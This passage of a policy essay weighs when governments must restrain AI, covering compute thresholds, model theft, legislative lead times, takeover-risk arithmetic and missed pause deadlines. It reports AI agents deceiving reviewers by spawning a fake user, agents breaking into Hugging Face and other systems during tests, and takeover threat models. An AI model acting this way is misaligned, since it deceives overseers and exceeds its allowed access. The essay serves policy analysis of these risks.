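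The spread of hardware is fairly easy to observe. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a small number of large data centres, and most of the chips are in the United States, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Two months later, the US government cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese firms. Even if 95% of chips stayed easy to track, the remaining 5% could be enough for a secret training run, and the number of chips such a run needs is falling.

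### How a compute threshold goes out of date

That number is falling because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. A widely used estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a fall of 2.8 times a year, which people usually round to three. If C₀ is the compute a capability needs today and r is the yearly factor, the compute it needs after t years is:

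C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

Suppose a law requires a permit for any training run above 10²⁶ operations because the government worries about models that take that much compute to train. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3), then after three years it is 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than 4% of the threshold, so a developer could train the model without a permit. To keep covering the same capability, the government would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

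The compute needed to train a model to a given capability probably falls by more than a factor of three each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the best current estimate, which includes the compute used for training after pretraining. It estimates that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The table below applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The chip counts assume a 100-day training run and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. Today's run would need about 29,000 chips.

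| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after one year | After three years | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | About 3,600 |
| 3 times (older estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 1,100 |
| 10 times (best estimate) | 10²⁵ | 10²³ | About 30 |
| 50 times (high end) | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1 |

Inspectors can find 29,000 chips from their power supply alone, but 30 chips fit in four servers and would be much harder to find. The threshold would still cover the leading companies as long as they kept using more compute for each new model, so governments could use it to monitor them, but it would not stop a particular capability from spreading.

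These figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and published estimates for pretraining range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a median of about 10× a year from direct comparisons between models, but their results ranged from 2× to 400× and they consider the method unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates, all 3× or 4× a year.

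These estimates all predate the 2026 acceleration. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes believes that compute efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent speed-up in AI research. If so, the true rate may now be above ten. The rate could fall again if the jump in OpenAI's pretraining was a one-off catch-up, as gw argues.

A better reason to think secret developers would progress more slowly than the table implies is that some methods bring smaller efficiency gains when developers use less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the Transformer would be over 20,000 times as efficient. Forethought's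 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that such methods therefore have no single efficiency gain. Someone with a few hidden chips would benefit much less from them than a large company does.

Epoch AI calculates that this accounts for only a 2.23-fold fall each year at 10²³ operations. At that rate, the model in the example would still need 9 × 10²⁴ operations after three years. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the result depends on extrapolating a trend across five orders of magnitude.

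Epoch AI also thinks that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, including text generated by stronger models. In one early case, developers trained a small model to imitate a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's ability using 3% of the compute. Developers who catch up this way depend partly on the leaders. If governments stopped the leaders, the followers might slow down too, though they could keep training on the output of models already in circulation.

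Even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute requirement falls about a thousandfold in ten years, so any fixed threshold eventually stops working. Barnett therefore thinks governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would have to restrict some research as well as training.

Developers may also get around a threshold through distributed training, which spreads one run across many clusters that are each too small to need monitoring. Barnett cites Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that a loose group of participants trained over the internet. Governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but both measures would make the regime more intrusive.

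### Models that nobody can take back

A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch thousands of small clusters instead of a few enormous ones. They also can't rely on a promise to delete the model, because nobody has a way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Ordinary training leaves copies of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on many chips and in many saved versions. The weights of the best public models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

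Barnett therefore thinks governments have to act before anyone trains such a model. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that can substantially help to build a harmful successor, so the last safe moment to act may be very close or already past. Claude was already leading part of Anthropic's AI research in August. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic has since warned investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". But Barnett offers no test for when help becomes substantial and concedes that nobody knows how to measure it, so the irreversible step that matters most to his argument is also the hardest to recognise.

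Once a developer publicly releases a model's weights and thousands of people download them, nobody can recall the model. Mowshowitz reported in November that GLM 5.3, from a Chinese series of mostly open models, could compromise the Firefox browser. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), two analysts asked whether they had been wrong about the hacking risks of open models. Neither case involves a catastrophe.

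Theft could have the same result even if no one chose to release a model. Christiano based his argument for slowing early on this risk in his interview with Patel. Suppose a company's AI is rapidly improving itself, and the company wants to stop because its systems are becoming dangerous. If its security is weak, a rival could steal the model weights, which would give it the current model, or the research methods, which would let it build the next one. Pausing would then give the rival the lead without stopping the technology, and a government that had ordered the pause would be under great pressure to cancel it. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause algorithmic progress now, while the systems worth stealing are still manageable, and to secure their weights and research secrets before they go further.

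*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes an expert who said in Toronto, "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough." He thinks one of the most likely routes to disaster is that the United States decides further development is unsafe only after an adversary has the technology.

There is strong evidence that AI companies are poorly secured. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how the startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Hacktron reached internal code and submitted a harmless change as proof. It did not take a frontier model's weights, which companies presumably guard more closely than an employee's account. Still, a national intelligence service has far more staff and patience than a startup. Research methods are harder to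 protect than weights because employees carry them in their heads. An earlier essay, *Lock down the labs* from Situational Awareness, argued that companies had to protect these methods years before they had a model worth stealing.

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* places most companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale. Resisting theft by the most capable states requires level five, which could take five years of research and a great deal of money. If Christiano's pause had to last that long, it would exceed the three years over which he puts the risk of takeover at about even. A shorter pause would leave some risk of theft. The argument also gives governments a reason to impose security standards quickly, which they can do without agreement on how fast AI should advance.

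### Who is acting?

Christiano sees another problem with waiting until AI systems are very capable. Such systems could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against one another. If the government then tried to shut them down, ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the crisis or whether officials or technology companies were abusing AI for their own ends. Some of the people needed to carry out an emergency order would hesitate if they suspected a coup.

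A UK AI Security Institute test this year offers a small precedent. A Claude agent created a second agent that posed as a user to help win approval for the first agent's malicious code, Field reports. This shows only that models will try the tactic, since deceiving a software maintainer is a much smaller feat than dividing a country. Governments could limit the damage from such confusion by agreeing in advance who may order a shutdown and what evidence they must publish, which would be much harder to do during an emergency.

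### Dependence and political money

Governments could also keep every technical means of restraining AI but find that using them would do too much damage. As businesses, armies and households come to rely on AI, restraining it would do more immediate harm. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post, estimates that stopping the AI race in 2023 would have cost investors tens of billions of dollars. By early 2026, the seven largest American technology companies made up 34% of the S&P 500 share index, so a fall in their value would hurt pension savers.

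That 34% overstates the dependence, since these companies also sell phones, advertising and ordinary cloud storage. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models, so a hospital that relied on one would lose nothing at first. The losses would fall mainly on investors who have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, a smaller group than users but a well-organised one. Barnett considers dependence difficult to reverse, but says job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI.

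Barnett is more hopeful about the industry's political influence, which is growing but which voters and legislators can reduce. He cites a finding by the campaign group Public Citizen that one in four federal lobbyists in the United States now works on AI, and points to Leading the Future, a political organisation that the industry launched in 2025. He also mentions an AI-generated news site, apparently funded by an AI company, that focused on discrediting critics. As models get better at persuasion, companies could use them to campaign against limits on those models.

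But AI companies don't all lobby in one direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. A chief executive can want a slowdown and still lobby against a particular bill, so what happens to the bills a company opposes is a better test of its influence than what its chief executive says.

### Keeping the option open

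Barnett's recommendations would not slow AI by themselves. He wants governments to locate existing chips, keep chip production concentrated and fund ways to check how chips are used. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and how much hardware they have, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. Governments could add outside audits or station inspectors permanently at the companies, as at American nuclear plants. The United States and China would begin exchanging information about their data centres and AI progress.

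The newsletter Import AI (2026) compares AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake pedal, and supports similar proposals for building a brake. In the personal essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Anthropic employee Carlsmith (2026) also wants society to be able to restrain AI when safety requires it, but worries that international restraint could concentrate power. The same worry applies to preparing for restraint, because a government that can see every large computer in its territory can use that knowledge for other purposes.

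Barnett admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning would have applied equally in 2024, so it can't be used to set a particular deadline. But one effect of delay can be estimated. By the best current estimate, algorithmic progress shrinks the smallest cluster governments need to watch to a tenth of its size with each year of delay.

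## How long binding rules take, and the date that follows

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of frontier models only in August 2026. If a law proposed today took as long, it would reach the same stage in early 2032. But California's frontier AI law took effect within a year of the bill's introduction, and New Zealand once banned a class of weapons in four weeks. How soon governments have to start depends on which of these cases AI regulation will resemble.

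### From proposal to enforcement

Legislators adopt a law when they approve its final text. The law enters into force when it becomes part of the legal system, but particular duties can take effect years later, and the authorities may get the power to punish violations later still. The table lists these steps separately. For treaties, it shows the time from the start of formal talks to the date when the first limit applied.

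| Rule | Proposal or first talks | Adoption | Entry into force | First limit or enforcement power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027 (planned) | 6 years 7 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 1 year |
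| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | July 1989 | 2 years 7 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests) | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | April 1997 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| New Zealand's ban on semi-automatic guns | April 2019 | April 2019 | April 2019 | April 2019 | 11 days |

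The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has applied in stages since, as Cooley notes. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties for another year. Its AI Office took a first enforcement step, still a long way from a fine, on 24 August 2026, just three weeks after its powers began. It sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

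Five years somewhat overstates how long the EU needs. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and the European Parliament added its version only in June 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the debate. From then, the EU took just over three years to reach enforcement.

The duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in fields such as hiring and policing, have taken longer. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, according to Paul Weiss. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the old deadline. The EU can therefore change a major law in about eight months when enough governments want it to, as they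 did with this delay.

The one-year figure for California also leaves out a failed first attempt. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits of the leading AI companies and a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener's narrower SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review. California therefore took 23 months to get from the first bill to a law in force. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 1047 would have sped up the state's AI policy by about two years.

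The time treaties take varies more than the time laws take. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in nine months, but scientists had published the warning in 1974. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in July 1963, after nearly five years of failed talks about a wider ban. They succeeded by leaving out underground tests, which let them avoid the dispute over inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes inspections, and it took twelve years to negotiate and more than four more to enter into force.

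New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms within a month after a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on 15 March 2019. The bill reached Parliament on 1 April and passed by 119 votes to 1 on 10 April, and the ban took effect two days later. Legislators could move this fast because everyone knew what a semi-automatic rifle was, the police already licensed gun owners, and the killings put pressure on them to act. Supporters of an AI deadline want governments to act before a disaster, when that pressure is missing.

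### Working backwards from the danger

Given a lead time and a forecast of the risk, one can estimate the chance that a law would come too late. If h is the risk of AI takeover in any one year, and it stays constant, the chance that takeover happens before a law binds after t years is:

P(t) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

Christiano's coin flip over three years, which assumes that AI develops at full speed, gives (1 − h)³ = 0.5, so h is about 21%. Someone much less worried might put the risk at 5% over ten years, which makes h about 0.5%. The table shows both, along with a version of the coin flip in which the yearly risk roughly doubles, from 9% to 18% to 33%. These figures are illustrations, because Christiano has not said how his risk divides between the years and the 5% is an assumption.

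| Law binds after | Coin flip over three years, even risk | Coin flip over three years, rising risk | 5% over ten years, even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Two years | 37% | 26% | 1% |
| Three years | 50% | 50% | 1.5% |

If the yearly risk rises over time instead of staying even, a law that binds within a year is more likely to come in time, but further delay adds more risk. Waiting from the second year to the third raises the chance that the law comes too late by 13 percentage points if the risk is even and by 24 if it is rising. A rising risk also gives someone with the lower estimate less reason to hurry. If the yearly risk doubled every year and still came to 5% over ten years, the chance of takeover within the first three years would be less than 0.04%.

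To get a date from these figures, a government also has to decide how much risk of being late it will accept, which is a political choice. Suppose it accepts 10%. Under the 50% estimate, the law has to bind within about five and a half months, or by roughly May 2027, so a bill that took as long as SB 53 would have had to start in May 2026. Under the 5% estimate, the government could wait the whole decade. If it accepted only a 1% risk under that estimate, the law would have to bind by about November 2028. A bill at California's pace could then start in late 2027, but a law at the AI Act's pace would have had to start in 2023.

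Guterres's one-year deadline looks late on the higher estimate. If governments agreed a treaty in November 2027 and took as long to apply its first limits as they did with the Montreal Protocol, those limits would start around September 2029. The chance of an AI takeover before then would be a little under half on the higher estimate and about 1.4% on the lower one.

The calculation so far assumes that the law removes all of the risk once it binds. Suppose instead that it removes about half, cutting the yearly risk from 21% to 11%. If this weaker law binds after one year, the risk over the three years is 37%, the same as under a perfect law that takes two years to bind. Under a perfect law that takes three years, the risk would be 50%. The weaker law would keep its advantage over that slower law until the fifth year, which leaves time to replace it with a better one.

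On the lower estimate, however, the slower, stronger law is better. A law that halves the risk after one year leaves a risk of about 2.8% over the decade, while a perfect law after three years leaves 1.5%. Two people who agree about how long laws take and what each bill would achieve can therefore still disagree about whether to rush, if they start from different risk estimates. This is why the dispute over Christiano's numbers matters even to legislators who have no opinion about AI research.

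### The case that regulation cannot keep up

This calculation tacitly assumes that the law will still fit the technology when it becomes binding. People who doubt that regulation can keep pace with AI would reject that assumption, and they have plenty of evidence. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 20 interviews and found one of the widest gaps ever between a technology and the policy on it. A British member of parliament told the newspaper that governments think in years rather than weeks or months.

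Definitions go out of date. The AI Act was drafted with uses like facial recognition in mind, and it largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe. The attack on Hugging Face happened during such testing, so Parekh says it falls into a grey zone. Official judgements go out of date just as quickly. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, a background paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, described the risks of frontier models as "for the moment, speculative and remote" in May 2025, fourteen months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

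SB 53 was in force by then, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that it "did not meet the threshold". The law defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, actually causes harm;
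- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The July attack was the largest known break-in by AI agents, but a law written to give early warning of catastrophe did not cover it because nobody was hurt and the agents were being tested.

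Regulators are also short of people. The European unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission appointed its 60-member scientific panel on such models only in June 2026. National governments are further behind. They had until August 2025 to name the office that would handle AI complaints and enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

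Even a well-staffed regulator would know less than the companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack in November. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations, but the state evidently still doesn't believe that its subpoenas have produced the full list of incidents.

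Together, these points make a serious case against legislating to a tight deadline. A government that hurries will write its rules around this year's models, with advice from the companies it wants to restrain, and leave enforcement to an office that cannot check compliance. It may then be stuck with those rules, since amending a law also takes months or years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that governments should begin with mandatory transparency because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

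The failure of SB 53 is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears, because legislators narrowed a broader bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, which included limiting some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, though he is defending his own bill. So the law missed the attack at least partly because of a political compromise in 2025, and a slower legislature facing the same lobbying might have written the same definition.

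The objection also applies less to simple rules. Regulators need detailed knowledge to decide whether a company has managed its risks well, but not to enforce a ban on connecting hacking tests to the internet. That ban would have suited the models of 2024 as well as those of 2026.

### Standards and powers prepared in advance

A common reply is that legislators should write only the general duty and let experts fill in the details, which they can revise without a new law. The EU tried this twice, with different results. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models in about ten months and finished it in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties applied. For high-risk systems, the EU relied on its standards bodies, which did not finish in time, so it postponed the duties to give them time to publish (Data Protection Report, 2026).

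The code may have gone faster because it covers a few large developers, while the high-risk standards cover thousands of products in many industries. That would be encouraging for frontier AI. But the companies that develop the models know the most about them, so experts who write a code in ten months will depend heavily on what those companies choose to tell them.

Emergency powers that already exist can cut the lead time from years to days. Boris Johnson announced England's first coronavirus lockdown on 23 March 2020, and it became legally binding on 26 March. Ministers could move this quickly because a 1984 public health law let them make regulations at once and ask Parliament to approve them afterwards. New Zealand's government used a similar power six days after the Christchurch murders to reclassify many semi-automatic guns by order, well before Parliament voted on the ban.

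The EU now has something comparable for AI, since 高 reports that the AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. This power would help against a dangerous product on the European market, but much less against a model that escaped during training in California. A government also has to know that there is an emergency, and several of the 2026 incidents came to light only months later. Legislators could also give officials the power to halt training, but passing that law would take the ordinary lead time. That is a reason to start early, even if nobody yet knows what the limits should be.

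Bonta's lawsuit is a partial alternative because general laws can already apply to AI companies. He relies on California's ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, neither of which needs a definition of frontier AI. He filed four months after the attack and wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices. An AI law drafted after the attack would probably not have reached a court as soon. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and may take years to decide, and the civil penalties he is seeking are only $2,500 per violation.

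### Rules that change without a new vote

A law can also provide for its own revision, though SB 53 does so weakly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the state's technology department has to recommend whether to change that definition by 1 January 2027, fifteen months after Newsom signed the bill. At Epoch AI's central estimate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to reach a given capability will have fallen about eighteenfold over those fifteen months. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to pass an amendment to change the definition. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power.

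Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority of members can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, and the new limit binds every member about six months after formal notice, without fresh ratification. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. Members voted in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. To cover a new chemical, however, they need an amendment that each country has to ratify.

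The same division would appear in AI. A regulator or treaty body could vote each year to lower a compute threshold, or legislators could write the yearly reduction into law. Legislators would have trouble choosing the figure because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. With a yearly vote, the regulator or treaty body could at least correct the rate. Neither method would help if developers found a route to dangerous capabilities that did not depend on training compute.

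Companies can also change their positions, which sometimes makes a law easier to amend. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

The most direct way to close the knowledge gap is to place independent evaluators inside the AI companies. METR spent weeks at Anthropic and days at OpenAI, and those visits produced much of what outsiders know about the July attack and the pace of AI research. But METR went in by invitation, and the companies limited what it could examine or publish. A regulator that relied on such visits would learn only what the companies were willing to show.

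A legal right of access would fix that, and the AI Office already has one. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require developers to give it access. California nearly adopted a weaker version. By July 2025, the bill SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wanted to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits in September.

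Without audits, it is hard to tell whether companies are even doing what the law requires. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has alleged that OpenAI broke its commitment to publish risk assessments. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

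Auditors were scarce in 2025, and the shortage is probably still the tightest constraint. A government can pass an access law in a year, but it cannot train several hundred people to investigate frontier models in that time, and AI companies pay far more than it does. It could start by hiring a few dozen, because only a handful of companies work at the frontier. These auditors would still miss things that the companies had missed. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January break-in by one of its models, and an on-site evaluator reading the same monitoring reports would probably not have noticed it sooner.

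## Fixed dates, triggers and the record of earlier deadlines

People have set dates for restraining AI before. One passed in September 2023, another in April 2026, and a third falls on 31 December 2026. AI has caused no catastrophe in that time, so critics can fairly ask why governments should take the next date seriously. Some of these dates were not predictions, and for those that were, the answer depends on what the people who chose them were predicting.

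### Six months from March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, who now number 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

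The letter's six-month pause was, strictly speaking, a length of time and not a deadline. It would have begun when the companies stopped, which they never did. The signatories gave no reason for choosing six months and did not predict a disaster by September, so it is wrong to call the letter a failed prophecy. They also didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out.

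The letter did not, however, bring about the pause it demanded. When the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, wrote, "No new laws have passed." After a year there had been further steps, including an order from President Biden that developers share safety test results with the government, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Yet Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

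### Eighteen months from October 2024

In *The case for targeted regulation*, dated 31 October 2024, Anthropic wrote, "Governments should urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months." This time the deadline was based on a forecast. The best score on SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, had risen from 1.96% to 49% in one year. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of science questions, the best score had risen from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, compared with 81.2% for human experts.

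Anthropic didn't explain why it chose eighteen months, but it did recall a warning from about a year earlier that frontier models might pose real risks within two to three years, through hacking and by helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That puts the danger between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. The eighteen months ended in the middle of that period, on 30 April 2026.

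Governments roughly half met this deadline. Anthropic had asked for simple rules requiring companies to publish their safety policies and test results, with some way to verify them. It preferred a federal law but would accept state laws. By the end of April, California's SB 53 was in force and New York had passed a similar law, but Congress had passed nothing comparable, and California had dropped the audits that would have verified what companies published.

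The forecast was more accurate on hacking than on weapons. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave the companies that run critical infrastructure a head start in fixing them, but Just Security, a law and policy site, objected that this left a government relying on a company's goodwill. Unauthorised users reportedly got access to Mythos anyway. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a few months after the eighteen months ended but within the two to three years. There is no comparable public case involving biological or chemical weapons. "Might pose real risks" is also loose enough that a company can count its own test results as confirmation.

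Anthropic's later *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) goes further, arguing that transparency "is no longer sufficient" and that governments need legal power to block dangerous models. This change would make sense if rules that suited the models of 2024 were too weak for those of 2026, though a critic could accuse the company of unfairly changing its demands. One risk of a fixed deadline is that a government meets it with a law that is already out of date.

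### The end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has the most demanding date of the three. It calls for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 that is already "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Red lines are bans on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit at all, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or a model copy itself without permission. Two civil society groups launched the call at the UN in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes.

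The organisers argue that waiting leaves governments less room to intervene while cross-border harm becomes more likely. They also cite forecasts published by Google DeepMind in 2024 of when AI might be able to copy itself and spread across the internet unaided. The end of 2026 falls between the earliest forecast, late 2025, and the median, 2027.

Governments will almost certainly miss this date. Their activity in the autumn of 2026 was considerable, but it consisted of calls and declarations:

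- On 7 September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking "where is the action?", as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports.
- Two weeks later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
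- On 9 November, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris declaration. The text in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the results that are not sensitive.

The United States objects to the whole approach. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that the United States and China agreed a narrow deal on AI incidents. When the campaign began, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open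 letter* called it unlikely that either country would slow down to enact red lines.

The organisers' plan for December was much more modest than their headline demand. They hoped for either a proposed General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers launching treaty talks. Even getting states to start talks is slow. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), ministers were still asking other states in September to begin treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples of a red line.

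Some cross-border harm did occur within the period. Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The forecast about self-copying AI can't be judged yet, because its median year hasn't started.

### When a date passes and nothing happens

A deadline can fail because governments don't act in time, or because the danger was never as close as forecasters thought. Limits are more urgent than before in the first case, while the delay did no harm in the second. The two cases look the same on the day after the deadline, because in both of them no law has passed and no disaster has happened.

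A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. Engineers spent years repairing computers that could not handle dates after 1999. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary.

A claim about probability is especially hard to refute this way. Christiano's 10% risk of takeover within a year implies a 90% chance that November 2027 arrives without one. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 0.5% expects the same quiet year with 99.5% confidence. Bayes' rule shows how far a quiet period should move a person who is unsure which of them is right:

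new odds = old odds × (chance of a quiet period on the higher estimate ÷ chance of one on the lower estimate)

A reader who starts out giving each view a 50% chance should lower Christiano's to 47% after one quiet year. His other estimate, a 50% risk over three years if AI development continues at full speed, is easier to test. Three quiet years would lower an undecided reader's confidence in it to 34%, and ten would lower it to about 9% if the yearly risk stayed constant. If governments or companies slowed AI down in the meantime, even ten quiet years would be weak evidence against the estimate, because it assumes no slowdown.

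A takeover might happen in the second year, so ten years is too long to wait to test the estimate. The steps that are supposed to lead to a takeover would provide better evidence. Christiano's estimate ought to fall a good deal if METR went back to Anthropic in late 2027 and found that progress had returned to its old pace, or if the UK AI Security Institute found that agents had become easier to monitor. It would also count against a forecaster if, over many predictions, events they rated at 10% happened far less than 10% of the time.

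Someone can consistently give the same figure each year if they believe the risk is constant, like the yearly risk of an earthquake. But Christiano's reason for worrying about the next three years is that AI research has begun to accelerate itself. If he gave the same even odds in 2029 for the same reason, listeners should trust them less.

The evidence that governments missed deadlines is clearer than the evidence that forecasters were wrong. But it comes from just three cases, and only Anthropic's included a forecast whose timeframe has mostly passed.

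### What a date is good for

A fixed date is useful to people who don't trust one another's measurements, because nobody has to measure anything to know that it has arrived. It also lets governments with different calendars prepare for the same meetings. The Red Lines organisers planned around a summit in India in February, the UN dialogue in Geneva in July and France's presidency of the G7, which ends on the same day as their deadline.

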